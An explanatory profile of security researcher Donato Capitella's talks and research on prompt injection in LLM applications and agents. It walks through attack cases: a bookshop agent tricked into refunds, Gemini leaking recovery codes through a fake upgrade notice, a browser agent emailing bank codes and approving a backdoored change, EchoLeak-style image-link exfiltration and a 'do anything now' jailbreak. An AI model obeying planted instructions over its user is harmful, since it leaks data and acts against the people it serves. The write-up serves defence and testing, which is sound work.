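# Donato Capitella's talks, workshops and interviews on LLM security

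## Who Donato Capitella is and how he came to LLM security in 2023

Donato Capitella is a software engineer and penetration tester. Organisations pay him to break into their systems and tell them how he did it. Since 2023 he has researched and tested software built around large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. He explains that work in conference talks, podcast interviews and a YouTube series, mostly to developers and security teams who deploy such software. His main subject is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the software gives the model to process. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a model immune to it, so most of his advice concerns the software around the model.

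He was a Principal Security Consultant at the security company WithSecure and now holds the same title at Reversec. In his earlier, conventional work at WithSecure, he led tests of websites and networks, ran simulated attacks on clients, and taught a course in secure software engineering. Long before that, he wrote software for a call centre.

Donato Capitella took a machine learning course at university, and it bored him. Some 12 or 13 years later, he tried ChatGPT. In Practical AI's *Threat modeling LLM apps* (2024), a podcast interview published on 22 August, he told the host, Daniel Whitenack, that he could not connect what he was seeing with what he remembered from the course, and wanted to know how ChatGPT worked. He was not motivated by security. He studied, built his own neural networks and started a YouTube series, LLM Chronicles, about what he was learning. In *Should you let ChatGPT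 control your browser?*, Capitella (2024) describes the series as whiteboard animations and coding labs that teach deep learning and language models, plus "the security bits".

Capitella moved into LLM security when WithSecure's customers began asking about generative AI. He was the person in the firm who had taken an interest in it, so he offered to look at what they were building. He told Practical AI in 2024 that this had started "last year". He gave the same order of events (curiosity, then deep learning, then clients, then attacks) to DeepSec (2024), a security conference in Vienna, when its organisers interviewed him before his talk. By November 2023 he had published research on hijacking a customer-service chatbot, which WithSecure's content manager Adam Pilkey summarised for a general audience. He has no known public talks from 2023, and his record for that year is mainly writing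 and video.

Practitioners probably listen to him because he tests the sort of system they are trying to ship and gives away things to practise on. His DeepSec slides link to three deliberately vulnerable applications, two online hacking challenges and an early version of Spikee, his open-source testing tool. He also seems to want the technology to succeed. He told Practical AI that as an engineer he loves autonomous agents, and that as a hacker he wants to see them everywhere so he can break every one. In the same interview he said he thinks most ethical hackers do it for fun and that society benefits as a by-product, although security firms like to present them as protectors of society.

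His employer sells the testing he recommends. The page for his first webinar on the subject, WithSecure's *Building Secure LLM Apps into Your Business* (2024), also advertised the company's help with finding security risks in generative AI projects. He told DeepSec that the usual automated tools for attacking models are benchmarks, more useful to people who build models than to application developers or security testers. That may well be right, but it also suits a consultancy that tests applications one at a time. Whitenack, who interviewed him, had a commercial interest too, since he runs PredictionGuard, a company that checks what models produce. Anyone can rerun Capitella's published demonstrations and read his code, but his remarks about what companies commonly get wrong are harder to check because he names no clients.

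### Public appearances, 2024 to 2026

Capitella's appearances are well documented up to early 2025, when he gave a 38-minute interview to the SecTools Podcast (2025). Records of his conference talks that year are less complete. An archive of security talks includes the abstract of 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), a session on testing with Spikee, but doesn't name the speaker. His appearances at SecureAI in Stockholm and a Black Hat event in Toronto are harder to confirm. SecureAI is a new conference whose dates come from SecureAI's *Toppnamn från OpenAI gästar internationell AI-konferens i Stockholm* (2025). The Toronto event was presumably SecTor (2025), which belongs to the Black Hat group of conferences. In October he returned to Whitenack's podcast for Practical AI's *Dealing with increasingly complicated agents* (2025).

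The only sources for 2026 are programme entries. BSidesLuxembourg scheduled him to speak in May (*Donato Capitella*, 2026), and OWASP (2026), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, scheduled him for its European conference in June.

| Date | Event | Session | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | WithSecure webinar | Building Secure LLM Apps into Your Business | Event page, with Janne Kauhanen |
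| 22 August 2024 | Practical AI, episode 283 | Threat modeling LLM apps | Published interview |
| 22 November 2024 | DeepSec, Vienna | Should you let ChatGPT control your browser? | Organiser's interview and slides |
| 20 February 2025 | SecTools Podcast, episode 56 | Interview | Published interview |
| 2025 | 44CON, London | Another Prompt Bites the Dust | Abstract without speaker's name |
| 23–24 September 2025 | SecureAI, Stockholm | Title unconfirmed | Event dates only |
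| 30 September–2 October 2025 | SecTor, Toronto | Title unconfirmed | Event dates only |
| 16 October 2025 | Practical AI | Dealing with increasingly complicated agents | Published interview |
| 8 May 2026 | BSidesLuxembourg | Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once | Scheduled |
| 26 June 2026 | OWASP Global AppSec EU, Vienna | Effort is All You Need | Scheduled, with Thomas Cross |

### How an application builds a prompt, and how text takes it over

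An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply for a particular job. One of Capitella's examples is a program that summarises email. The developer writes a fixed instruction asking for a summary. When an email arrives, the program adds its text after the instruction and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model generates its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it, and the program shows the reply to the user.

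So the prompt has at least two authors. The developer wrote the instruction, the email may come from a stranger, and the model receives both as one sequence of words. Developers can label the parts, for instance with OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, which marks which text came from the user and which from elsewhere. But Pilkey (2023) concedes in *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* that such labels only reduce the influence of planted text. Many applications also add text from other authors through retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt.

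In his DeepSec slides, Capitella shows what can go wrong with an example he credits to the programmer Simon Willison, who published it in April 2023. An application asks the model to translate the text that follows into French and return the translation in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The user then submits an instruction to forget about French and put a sentence about a security hole into the speech of an eighteenth-century pirate. The model replies in pirate English, wrapped in the JSON the developer had asked for, so a program that checked only the format would accept it.

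This is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it was given as data. The name is based on SQL injection, a much older attack in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command.

The translation example is a direct prompt injection, because the user who submits the text also wants to change the task, and it does little harm. Pilkey reports from Capitella's 2023 research that an injection probably cannot do much damage when the model has no connection to other users or systems.

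Indirect prompt injection is more worrying. A third party plants the text in material, such as a web page or an email, that the application later reads on someone else's behalf. Capitella gives the example of recruitment software. An applicant hides instructions in a job application, and when a recruiter asks the software about the candidates, the model follows those instructions. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may not notice anything wrong. Capitella says this kind of attack can be used to manipulate the user or steal data that the application can access.

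A jailbreak is input that gets a model to ignore the restrictions its makers or operators have set. Typically, a user talks the model into producing material that its training should have led it to refuse, and no third party is involved. Capitella uses the term loosely. He often says "prompt injection, jailbreaking" together, and his slides describe an attack through a document as a jailbreak embedded in data. This is somewhat excusable, since planted text may also have to overcome the model's training before it works. But he worries less about jailbreaks. He told Practical AI in 2024 that within a year or two people would stop caring much whether someone could get a drug recipe out of a chatbot. He thought attacks that turn an application against a victim would still matter, and added that many people hate him for saying so.

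Developers often respond to both problems with guardrails, which are checks that try to detect or block unwanted text in a model's input or output. A guardrail is separate from the model, so it can stop a message before the model receives it or hold back a reply before the user sees it. Guardrails can also be used for purposes other than stopping attacks. One of Capitella's examples is a financial assistant that declines questions about politics.

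### Agents, and the bookshop experiment of 2023

The security risks grow once a model can take actions. A tool is a function or programming interface that the model can call to read data or take an action. An agent is an LLM application in which the model can choose and call tools, usually in a loop. Capitella's 2023 research examined a common agent design called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought about the task and, if necessary, names a tool to use. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an "observation". The model then reads the longer text and writes another thought, and the cycle repeats until it can answer.

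Capitella built an agent that used this loop so that he could attack it. As Pilkey describes it, the agent was a customer-service chatbot for a fictional online bookshop, running on GPT-4. It could look up a customer's orders and decide on refunds, which the shop's policy allowed for orders that had not arrived within two weeks. Capitella played a customer whose order did not qualify. In his chat messages, he supplied false order details, including dates, presented so that the model treated them as the result of a lookup it had already made. The false dates made the order appear late, and the agent processed the refund.

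Pilkey calls the agent a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The customer could not issue refunds, but the agent could, and it had no reliable way to tell a genuine database result from a customer's imitation because both reached it as text. This was also a direct injection, with the customer attacking the shop, which shows that direct injection can cause harm once the model has a useful tool. Capitella had built the target himself, so the experiment showed that the attack was possible but not how many real shops were vulnerable to it.

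The remedies that Pilkey drew from the research start with limiting what a successful attack can reach. The model should have access only to what it needs, and a person should approve critical operations. Control over decisions should stay outside the model, and the software should never simply trust the model's replies. The tools need securing too, because an agent that reads from a compromised system will make bad decisions even if the model behaves well. Apart from the markup labels, nearly all of these remedies concern the design of the system, and none is a text filter. The idea of an untrusted model inside a controlled system was there from the start, though filters took up much more of his advice over the following year.

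It also explains his reaction when Whitenack asked him on Practical AI which LLM is the most secure. Capitella called the question "pretty meaningless" and compared it to asking whether a knife can hurt someone, since a knife that cuts well can always be misused and what matters is how the cook handles it. He would rather ask what data the application feeds to the model, which of its inputs an attacker controls, and who would be the victim. Security people call the answers a threat model. For the bookshop, the data is order records, the attacker controls the chat window, and the victim is the shop. The answers looked much worse for his next target, an agent that could click and type in a user's own web browser.

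## 2024: How applications are hijacked, and why he doubts the model can be fixed

Capitella told Practical AI in 2024 that an LLM application can leak only the data someone has given it, which is why his threat model starts with the data. The demonstrations he presented that year all use much the same technique, and the damage grows with what the model can access.

In the recruitment tool, one of the practice applications he gives away, a job applicant tampers with the reply the recruiter gets. The same attack works against an assistant that reads someone's email, where there is more to steal.

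### Gemini and the false upgrade

Capitella's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes an attack on Gemini Advanced that he reported to Google on 19 May 2024. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for Gemini. When the victim later asks Gemini to summarise recent messages, it reads those instructions and adds a notice to the end of the summary. The notice offers an upgrade to a new version of Gemini and supplies an activation code, which is a disguised secret from another email, such as a login recovery code. If the victim submits the code to get the upgrade, the attacker receives the secret.

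He had tried easier attacks, but Google had blocked them. Gemini would not produce images or links that sent the secret out in their web addresses, so the attacker needed the victim to pass it on. On Practical AI he described the attack less precisely, as a link that gives away private information when the victim follows it. The injection itself still worked. Google classed it as an abuse risk and told him on 31 May that there would be no fix for the moment.

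Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, reported a later, similar attack on Gemini, in which researchers at SafeBreach Labs planted instructions in a WhatsApp message. Gemini read them in the phone's notification and leaked the user's data.

### The browser agent

With a browser agent, the attacker no longer needs the victim's help. WithSecure Labs, the research arm of Capitella's employer, built its demonstration on Taxy AI, an open-source prototype that works inside the user's own browser. The agent could act on a web page only by clicking an element or typing into a field, but that is enough for an attack when the user is logged in to their email.

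The user asks the agent to summarise the new emails, one of which is from the attacker. After opening that email, the agent stops summarising, searches the mailbox for a bank code and emails the code to the attacker. Capitella described a variant on Practical AI in which the agent is shopping for computer parts when a web page diverts it to the mailbox to fetch a two-factor login code.

WithSecure Labs also attacked a programmer who used the agent on GitHub, a site where developers store code and review each other's changes. The attacker proposed a change containing a backdoor and filed a bug report with instructions in it. When the programmer asked the agent to review open bug reports, it followed those instructions to the proposed change. There it followed more hidden instructions and approved the change, putting the programmer and everyone who later runs the code at risk.

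Taxy AI uses a version of the ReAct loop from the bookshop experiment, which explains how one email can take over the whole job. On each turn, the software assembles a new prompt from its standing instructions, the user's task, the model's earlier thoughts and actions, and the current page. The page that results from the model's action is the next observation. Once the agent leaves the malicious email, the email's text drops out of the prompt. But by then the model has copied the attacker's task into a thought, and the software includes that thought in every later prompt as the agent's own memory.

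All of this happened on screen, where an attentive user could have stopped it. An attacker might try to hide the attack by making the model keep its thoughts vague, but those thoughts were Taxy AI's only memory, so the agent would lose track of what it had done and was likely to repeat the same steps. WithSecure Labs expected attacks to be much easier to hide in more sophisticated agents, which have a separate memory that users never see.

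Prototypes are easy to attack, but finished products have not done much better so far. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes how Zenity Labs turned five commercial AI browsers against their users at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, without the victim clicking on anything. Researchers at the University of Washington, who presented their own attacks that April, found that browsers which gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. One of them, David Kohlbrenner, said browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

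### Why he thinks training will not fix it

Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database parses each command into a tree, which lets them mark a customer's text as data that the database will not run. WithSecure Labs points out that language models do no such parsing, so a model has to infer from the meaning which words are instructions and which are data.

Capitella also argues that the model has no reliable order of authority, although a developer's instruction should outrank a sentence in a stranger's email. His DeepSec slides list the lack of a clear hierarchy beside the lack of separation as the root of the problem. Few people in the field would dispute this part. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on teaching models that order, calls the same two faults "the common diagnosis".

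Capitella doubts that training can stop prompt injection because of the number of different sequences a model might read or write. He assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models work with, and room for 100,000 of them at once. That allows 50,000^100,000 possible sequences, or about 10^469,897. A Rubik's cube, by comparison, has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Capitella argues that this covers the prompts people normally send, a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and leaves the rest to attackers. The problem "looks intractable to me", he told Practical AI, adding that he would love a later guest to prove him wrong.

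The arithmetic is right, but low coverage alone doesn't show that training will fail. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. More importantly, models generalise. A model can translate a sentence nobody has written before, even though its training covered a tiny share of possible sentences. Resistance to attack might generalise in the same way.

But nobody is trying to make a translator fail, so one that gets a single sentence in a million wrong is superb. An attacker will search for the rare input that makes a model fail, and can then reuse it. So his case depends on whether attackers can still find such inputs after the model has been trained well.

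### How trained models have held up

OpenAI researchers had already tried to teach a model which instructions should take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above text from web pages and other tools. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples of conflicting instructions, in which the correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text.

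Resistance rose by up to 63% on Wallace and colleagues' tests. It also rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks, which is real evidence against the pure coverage argument. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". Capitella told Practical AI that when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which it had trained this way, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter broke it within about ten minutes. Capitella still called the method a good effort.

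The best test of an attacker who searches for what works came the following year, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier tests had usually replayed a fixed list of known attacks or used weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead designed their attacks around each defence, using software that proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

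One of the 12, Meta SecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection. Its makers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test, but the automated search raised that to 96%. In most attempts against the trained defences, the attacking text was written to look like an instruction from the system, which is the confusion of authority that Capitella describes. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time.

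Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that a real attacker might not get. They tested whether the defences could be broken and did not try to measure the resources a criminal would need. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that training on known attacks will be enough.

Newer commercial models are harder to break, but the advantage shrinks when an attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Anthropic's late-2025 model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some test scenarios must have held up much better than others. Some rival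 models had attack success rates as high as 92%.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

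A public competition in 2026 tested a wider range of models. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

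OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that by July, the company's latest models did so well on the common tests that the tests were no longer useful. The company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find the weaknesses those tests missed. In October, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported OpenAI's results for the model, one of its newest, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A failure rate of almost 3% is impressive for a model but poor for a security control, especially since Capitella worries most about indirect injection.

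Independent results from the same month look worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise when no defences were added. These figures come from different tests with different attackers, so they can't show a trend, but nobody has reduced successful attacks to zero in all of them. Capitella's conclusion therefore still holds, though because attackers keep finding ways in and not because the search space is so large. It also fits his later view that the solution lies outside the model.

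### Is there a mathematical limit?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that any finite set of guardrails will let some hostile prompt through. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

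His proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt". For any n, the statement is true of some hostile prompt, because there are infinitely many hostile prompts but only finitely many programs that short. If a checker could prove it for one of them, someone could write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof and prints the first prompt the checker certifies. The only part of that program that changes with n is n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so for such n the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt.

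The step from there to guardrails is weak. The checker has failed to prove how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without that proof. A guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no attack through. The claim can therefore hold for all guardrails only if they must also let useful requests pass, and the proof doesn't include that condition.

Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe for finding the prompts, so defenders still gain by updating their rules. NIST describes the practical aim as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible with or without the theorem. For Capitella's purposes, the experiments in which people broke the defences are much better evidence than the theorem.

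### Three claims from 2024

Capitella told Practical AI that more capable models typically give an attacker more ways in. He called this counterintuitive, and it now looks wrong as a general rule. In the 2026 competition, resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its very capable Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, although its other agent-safety results were broadly similar to those of earlier models. A weaker version of the claim may still hold, since people give capable models bigger jobs. Opus 4.6 was far easier to attack when it had a graphical interface than when it was limited to code.

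Capitella was more hopeful when he spoke to DeepSec, describing jailbreaks and prompt injection as "just a facet of reasoning issues" that he expected some further advance in intelligence to eliminate. Models have since become much better at reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Yet PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports that injection still works on frontier models from every provider, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in finding such problems.

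Better reasoning may not fix part of the problem, even if he meant a bigger advance than any so far. A model can't tell whether an instruction to forward an invoice came from the user or a hostile stranger just by reasoning about the sentence. It depends on the surrounding software to label text correctly, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how models trained to respect those labels give hostile text more authority when it is mislabeled.

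His prediction that people would soon stop caring much about dangerous recipes has fared worst. Almost two years after he made it, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model whose safeguards pass queries on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November the company was selling Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, to everyone, while organisations had to apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for work in those fields.

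Capitella's prediction makes most sense if a chatbot can only repeat what a determined person could look up anyway. Anthropic seems to agree with him about that kind of material. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported, the company replied that the genuine outputs contained only general information that was already publicly available. But Capitella didn't allow for how much more the models would soon be able to add.

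## 2024 to 2025: Checking text, locking out attackers and testing applications

In 2024 Capitella used a security canvas to show developers how to protect a product if attackers can always find some input that hijacks its model. The canvas is a one-page diagram with the model in the middle and controls on the text going in, the text coming out and any tools the model can call. WithSecure offered it as a download with his April webinar, and it had reached version 2.1 by DeepSec in November.

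Capitella drew his canvas because the usual reference, OWASP's top ten for LLM applications, didn't suit his clients. It is a list of risks, with prompt injection first. He told Practical AI in 2024 that people who have to put an application into production need a list of things to do. The canvas has three numbered rules: treat the model as untrusted, validate its outputs, and validate its inputs.

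The other two rules follow from the first. Capitella compares a model's reply to an email from an unknown address asking you to send money to a bank account. You would check the email before paying, and a model's reply needs the same check whether the model invented its content or an attacker planted it. An agent's request to use a tool is also model output, so he wants a person to approve every sensitive action. This control works only if the person reads the requests, and someone who approves dozens of routine ones a day will probably stop reading them.

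### Outputs first

Capitella explains the canvas backwards, starting with the output because the application will either show it to a user or act on it. His main example is an image link.

Many chat interfaces accept Markdown, a simple formatting notation that can include an image stored on another website. The user's browser loads the image by requesting its web address. An attacker who has hijacked the model gets it to write an image link to the attacker's own server, with private data added to the end of the address. The browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log. The user doesn't have to click on anything and may see only a broken picture.

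Capitella advises developers to allow only the kinds of content the application needs, and to block links, scripts and images unless their addresses are on an approved list. Developers can add a second barrier with a Content Security Policy, which limits the sites the browser can load content from. He admits that outputs are the hardest part to check. A hijacked model can write a sentence telling the user to send money somewhere, without including a link that could be blocked.

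His 2025 example of an output filter failing was EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three defences. The attacker emailed the victim, and Microsoft's injection detector let the email through because it read like ordinary business correspondence. When the victim later asked a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email and put private data into an image link. The filter that should have removed outside links missed this one because it used a less common notation. The browser's policy blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker.

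Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it on a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system, which seems overstated. Willison (2025) described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

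EchoLeak supports Capitella's preference for approved lists, since the link filter looked for a known bad pattern and failed. But the approved list failed too, because one service on it would contact sites that were not on it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot, in which the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site and Copilot put data from the victim's mailbox into an image address. Microsoft had a check that made such images harmless, but it ran only once the reply was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the reply as it arrived, had already requested the image, this time through Bing. Microsoft has since patched this too.

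### Inputs, and the judge that attackers can corrupt

Most of the input checks Capitella recommends are quite ordinary. An application that handles short messages doesn't need to accept 50,000 tokens, which would be expensive even from an honest user. An application meant for English should check that its input is in English, because models have had less training in rarer languages and some jailbreaks exploit this.

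In Capitella's view, a chatbot should keep to its subject. He recalled writing call-centre software that limited staff to fixed paths depending on what the caller said, and he thinks some chatbots should work the same way. For emails and web pages, he would check where the text came from. Security teams have long judged the reputation of domains and don't need a language model to do it.

These checks restrict what an attacker can send, but none of them can detect an injection. An injection in a short English email on a suitable subject from a reputable domain would pass them all.

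Developers often use another LLM to detect attacks. Capitella told Practical AI that probably the biggest issue he saw was people assuming that every security control in an LLM application needs an LLM too. He particularly warns about using an LLM to judge whether a message is hostile, because the judge has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions about what verdict to give. He would typically use a smaller classifier such as BERT, an older kind of language model that developers can train to sort text into categories. Such a classifier doesn't follow instructions, though an attacker can still write something it misclassifies, as happened with EchoLeak. He hasn't ruled out LLM judges, and version 2.1 of the canvas still lists them as an option.

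Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) studied a cleverer scheme, known-answer detection, in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*. The defender gives a model the suspect text along with a small task whose answer is known. If that answer doesn't come back, the defender assumes the text has hijacked the model and blocks the text. Defences built this way had near-perfect reported results, but Choudhary and colleagues found a structural flaw that undermines the approach.

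Capitella also recommends spotlighting, which marks the data in a prompt to help the model tell it apart from the instructions. By October 2025 his team had developed an attack against the technique.

### Guardrails as alarms

In 2024 Capitella guessed that these checks would stop "80% of the attacks, maybe". He said that a company that adds them without monitoring, and without acting on what it sees, is really doing nothing. He has no complete fix to recommend for prompt injection, as he would for SQL injection. An attacker might get lucky on the third try, so Capitella wants the application to suspend the account before then. He also wants it to alert the security team, who otherwise won't know that one user has set off four input checks in a minute.

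In his January 2025 tutorial *Spikee*, Capitella said the application should count suspicious messages per user, restrict or suspend anyone who passes a set threshold, and keep logs for later investigation.

In October 2025 he told Practical AI that a guardrail is "your detection feedback loop", and that protection comes from acting on what it detects, though people wrongly think the guardrail itself protects them. He compared jailbreaking to guessing passwords. He said a determined attacker will eventually succeed, so defenders should find out how many attempts that takes and allow fewer.

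The arithmetic supports Capitella's case for lockouts if each attempt is unlikely to work. If every attempt has a 1% chance of working, regardless of what happened before, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 3% after 3 attempts and 63% after 100, so stopping the attacker after three is clearly worthwhile. But if the chance is 20%, which is what his 80% guess would mean if every attack that got past the checks succeeded, an attacker succeeds within three attempts 49% of the time, and a lockout does little to help.

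Attacks are also harder to count than wrong passwords. A login system detects every wrong password, but a guardrail counts only the attacks it recognises, so an attacker whose messages look harmless can keep trying without reaching the limit.

The comparison is weakest for indirect injection. The EchoLeak attacker had no Copilot account to suspend and only needed to send an email. The planted text reaches the model while the victim is using it, so a simple three-strikes rule would lock out the victim, which an attacker might even do on purpose. The company could block the sender instead, but it is easy to get a new email address. An attacker can also subscribe to the same product, practise on it privately and send the victim only the version that works. Similarly, a thief who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can guess at home, where no lockout applies.

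Locking out direct attackers works better when it is hard for them to get another account. A bank makes customers pass identity checks, so a lost account is hard to replace, but a free chatbot may ask only for another email address.

Honest users can set off alarms too. Whitenack, who was interviewing Capitella again, pointed out that every injection detector raises false alarms, though he agreed that several alarms are much better evidence than one. Repeated alarms are weaker evidence when a user's harmless messages all look suspicious for the same reason. Someone on a fraud team who pastes suspicious emails into an assistant all day could set off one false alarm after another, whereas three in a row would be a one-in-a-million event if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100 at random. Capitella had allowed for this in 2024, when he said that a burst of alarms may mean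 the checks are faulty, and that the company should look into it before its users leave.

### Measuring the effort with Spikee

If an attacker's effort matters, testers need a way to measure it. Capitella's team began testing LLM applications by hand in 2023 and then wrote scripts to save time. The scripts grew into Spikee, the Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation, which WithSecure released as open source in January 2025.

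Existing tools didn't suit Capitella's tests of clients' applications. The benchmarks he lists in his DeepSec slides, such as garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval, use very large sets of prompts and give results that are hard to act on. A client's application may have no chat box, only a button that summarises an email. He usually has five or six days for a test, some clients let him send only 1,000 prompts a day, and he may be on an isolated network where he can't call an outside model to judge the replies.

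With Spikee, the tester spends the first day writing a small connector that sends text to the application and collects the result. Connecting to an application can be awkward. One colleague struggled with a chatbot's communication protocol for a day, then gave up and had the connector operate the chatbot through a web browser. Another had to put a file in cloud storage, trigger the application and retrieve a second file a minute later.

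Next, the tester builds a set of attacks. Spikee combines ordinary documents, known jailbreaks and instructions that represent the attacker's goal. The tester mostly changes the goals to match the client's concerns, such as data theft, and this takes five or ten minutes. Spikee checks each reply for a canary, a piece of text that should appear only if the attack worked, so it doesn't need a judge model. It then reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their goal. The tester can repeat the run with techniques that disguise the attacks, and Capitella says the rate typically goes up.

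In his tutorial, Capitella tests a demonstration webmail service with a button that summarises the inbox. One email contains a password-reset link. The attacker sends a dull-looking message about holiday cover that hides instructions to put the secret code from that link into an image address. Capitella tried 60 versions, and 19 worked, an attack success rate of 31.67%.

That figure depends on his choice of attacks as much as on the application. The 60 versions used 15 styles of jailbreak. Seven styles, accounting for 24 attempts, never worked, including the famous one that tells the model it can "do anything now". Without those attempts, the success rate would have been 53%. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing the same application before and after a change, which is how Capitella recommends using it. The risk also depends on what happens to the reply. If the webmail service had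 refused to load images from outside sites, the success rate would have been the same, but none of those 19 replies could have leaked the code automatically.

He warns that a low rate doesn't make an application secure, because this version of Spikee didn't adapt its attacks to the target. Nasr and colleagues later showed how much adapting attacks can matter. Reversec Labs' *spikee* guide now presents the tool as a way to find out whether standard techniques can break a system or an attacker would need new ones, which seems a fair description of what a five-day test can show.

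Spikee can now adjust its attacks in response to the replies, and can test bare models and guardrails as well as applications, according to Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*. Capitella had advertised Spikee at DeepSec as needing no judge model, but canaries work badly for some tests. For example, no single phrase shows that a chatbot has given investment advice, which some of his clients fear they would be liable for. Spikee now offers model judges for such cases. In February 2026, Capitella and his colleague Thomas Cross published a guide to saving replies from an isolated network and judging them later.

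The abstract for the 2025 44CON session promised concrete outcomes such as stolen data and social engineering in place of "vague 'AI risk'".

### Practice targets and training

Capitella showed two public challenges at DeepSec, MyLLMBank and MyLLMDoc. His three practice applications are the recruitment tool, an email agent and a general LLM agent. They are a sensible way to teach the subject because a developer can follow an attack from the planted email to the stolen data without hurting anyone.

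He also trains Reversec's consultants. He had finished a training session half an hour before his October 2025 interview, and said the company needed more people who could do this work because its pipeline of generative AI projects had roughly tripled. His documented public sessions are talks and a webinar with two demonstrations. The closest to a public workshop is his 2026 BSidesLuxembourg session, *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once*. The organisers put it in a workshop room, but Capitella describes it as a talk in his abstract.

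## 2025 to 2026: Designing the system around an untrusted model

In August 2024, Capitella told Practical AI that agents were the promise of LLMs, "unfulfilled yet". Most of his clients were then building internal chatbots or tools for searching their own documents. By October 2025, when he returned to Practical AI, agents made up a lot of what his team tested. Many of them handled customer support. When an email came in, the agent looked up the customer's account and history. It then either acted by itself or suggested an action for an employee to approve, sometimes with a draft reply.

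These are one consultancy's clients, and Capitella calls almost any application "agentic" if its model can use an outside tool. Still, the change explains why his team now spent most of its effort on access control (who is allowed to do what).

### Why a tool for the model is a tool for the attacker

Capitella's central rule is that any tool a developer gives a model is also available to anyone who controls part of the model's input. The rule makes most sense as a worst case to plan for, since models resist many injections.

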